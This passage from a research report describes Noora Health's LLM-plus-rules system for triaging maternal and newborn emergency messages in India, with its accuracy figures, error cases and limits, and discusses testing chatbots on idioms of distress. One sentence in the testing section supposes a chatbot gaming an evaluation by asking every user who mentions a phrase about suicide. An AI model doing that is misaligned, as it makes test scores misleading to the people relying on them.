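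### A symptom vocabulary and fixed rules

The best-tested system of this kind deals with physical symptoms. Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies in India. Its nurses need to know which messages are emergencies. Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India*, describe how the organisation split this decision into steps:

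1. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates the message into English.
2. The model then picks out symptoms from a list written by clinicians, which links 745 phrases that patients use to 184 symptoms. The romanized Hindi *bachcha move nahi kar raha* ("the baby isn't moving"), for instance, becomes "reduced fetal movement".
3. The model also notes any context in the message, such as the stage of pregnancy.
4. A conventional program applies 231 fixed rules to the symptoms, the context and the patient's record. Reduced fetal movement is an emergency from the fourth month of pregnancy but not before.

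The researchers compared this system with two others on 427 real messages, of which clinicians had labelled 147 as emergencies. All three systems used the same model and translations. The counts below were calculated from the published rates.

| System | Emergencies caught (of 147) | False alarms (of 280) |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides, using a list of danger signs | 83 | 44 |
| The model decides, using the clinicians' rules | 123 | 87 |
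| The model extracts symptoms and a program applies the rules | 119 | 73 |

Writing down the clinicians' rules produced the largest improvement. Taking the decision away from the model did not measurably improve accuracy, since the last two systems' results were too close to tell apart. Much of the gain came from a lower threshold for raising the alarm, while sensitivity (d′) rose more modestly, from about 1.2 to 1.5.

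Separate steps let clinicians see where a mistake happened. The system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167 because the relevant rule covered only women already registered as high-risk, and the remedy was to widen the rule. It raised a false alarm when a woman asked about swelling on her unborn baby's lungs and the model recorded that the woman had difficulty breathing. Changing the rules would not fix that misreading. The steps roughly match the distinction between errors of meaning and errors of threshold, and few other systems let anyone check them separately.

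Since June 2026 the system has sorted 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses judged 17.8% of these flags needless, compared with the 38% that clinicians judged needless in the test. New rules may explain part of the improvement, but busy nurses may also let doubtful flags stand. Missed emergencies reportedly did not increase, but that finding depends on the same nurses noticing them.

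The system doesn't ask follow-up questions, a weakness that matters more for emotional distress. If a message leaves out the stage of pregnancy and the patient's record is out of date, the system applies the wrong rule. Noora Health trains its nurses to ask for such details, but a chatbot used alone would have nobody to do so.

### Word lists that date and flatten

A system that uses a list like Noora Health's can only recognise what somebody has put on the list. Noora Health's system missed a woman who was past her due date because its vocabulary had no entry for being overdue. Staff also have to update the list as language changes. Noora Health's clinicians added 48 rules in the months after the launch, so this is possible for an organisation that employs clinicians and gets thousands of messages a day to learn from, but few speakers of Bambara or Khoekhoegowab can count on a service with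 either.

The objection that lists oversimplify meaning is harder to answer. "Bleeding" has much the same medical significance whoever says it, but *dusukasi* has no single equivalent in psychiatry. Cork and colleagues criticise a Sri Lankan study that kept only the idioms that correlated with depression and concluded that the others were not useful for detecting illness. The discarded idioms may have described kinds of suffering that the diagnosis of depression leaves out. Cork and colleagues also warn that even careful translation may fail for some idioms.

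A better entry for "tired heart" could list emotional exhaustion and a bodily feeling as possible meanings, record which speakers use each and when somebody last checked, note that the phrase covers both mild and severe distress, and include a question to ask the user. A model could then decide what to ask without assuming any one meaning. Nobody appears to have tested this. A test would need to compare a model using such entries with a current model that has no list, since the strongest models may already know the common idioms.

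### What an adequate test would need

No test has shown whether any of these remedies helps people whose idioms a model misreads. Such a test would use reports that people wrote about their own distress, in their own language and usual script. It would also include harmless uses of the same phrases, and the researchers would publish both community and clinical labels. Noora Health's two clinicians disagreed on 17% of messages even with the patient's record in front of them, so a single label would hide such disagreements.

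The results should show over-estimation and under-estimation separately for each language, which takes more cases than most studies have. Noora Health's test set had 11 emergencies in Punjabi. The system caught eight of them, but with so few cases, the margin of error puts its detection rate anywhere from 45% to 100%. To measure a miss rate of 20% to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 246 severe cases in each language. If one report in ten is severe, that means nearly 2,500 reports per language.

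The test also has to let the model ask questions, as the one described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) does. Clinicians design simulated users, some of whom hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them, and a second model scores whether the chatbot detects the risk and follows up with clear, direct questions. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) describes a validation study of the method that used 90 such conversations, with simulated users who ranged from open to guarded. A version for other languages would need simulated users written by native speakers. It should also give credit for asking what a phrase means, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by asking every user who mentions a tired heart whether they want to die.

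Only real users, not simulated ones, can say whether they felt understood. Researchers would have to ask them a few days later what they had meant, whether the chatbot's reply fitted, and whether they had found any help. Noora Health plans a randomised trial of its chatbot's effect on patients' health. No comparable trial seems to exist for people who tell a chatbot about emotional distress in a language other than English.
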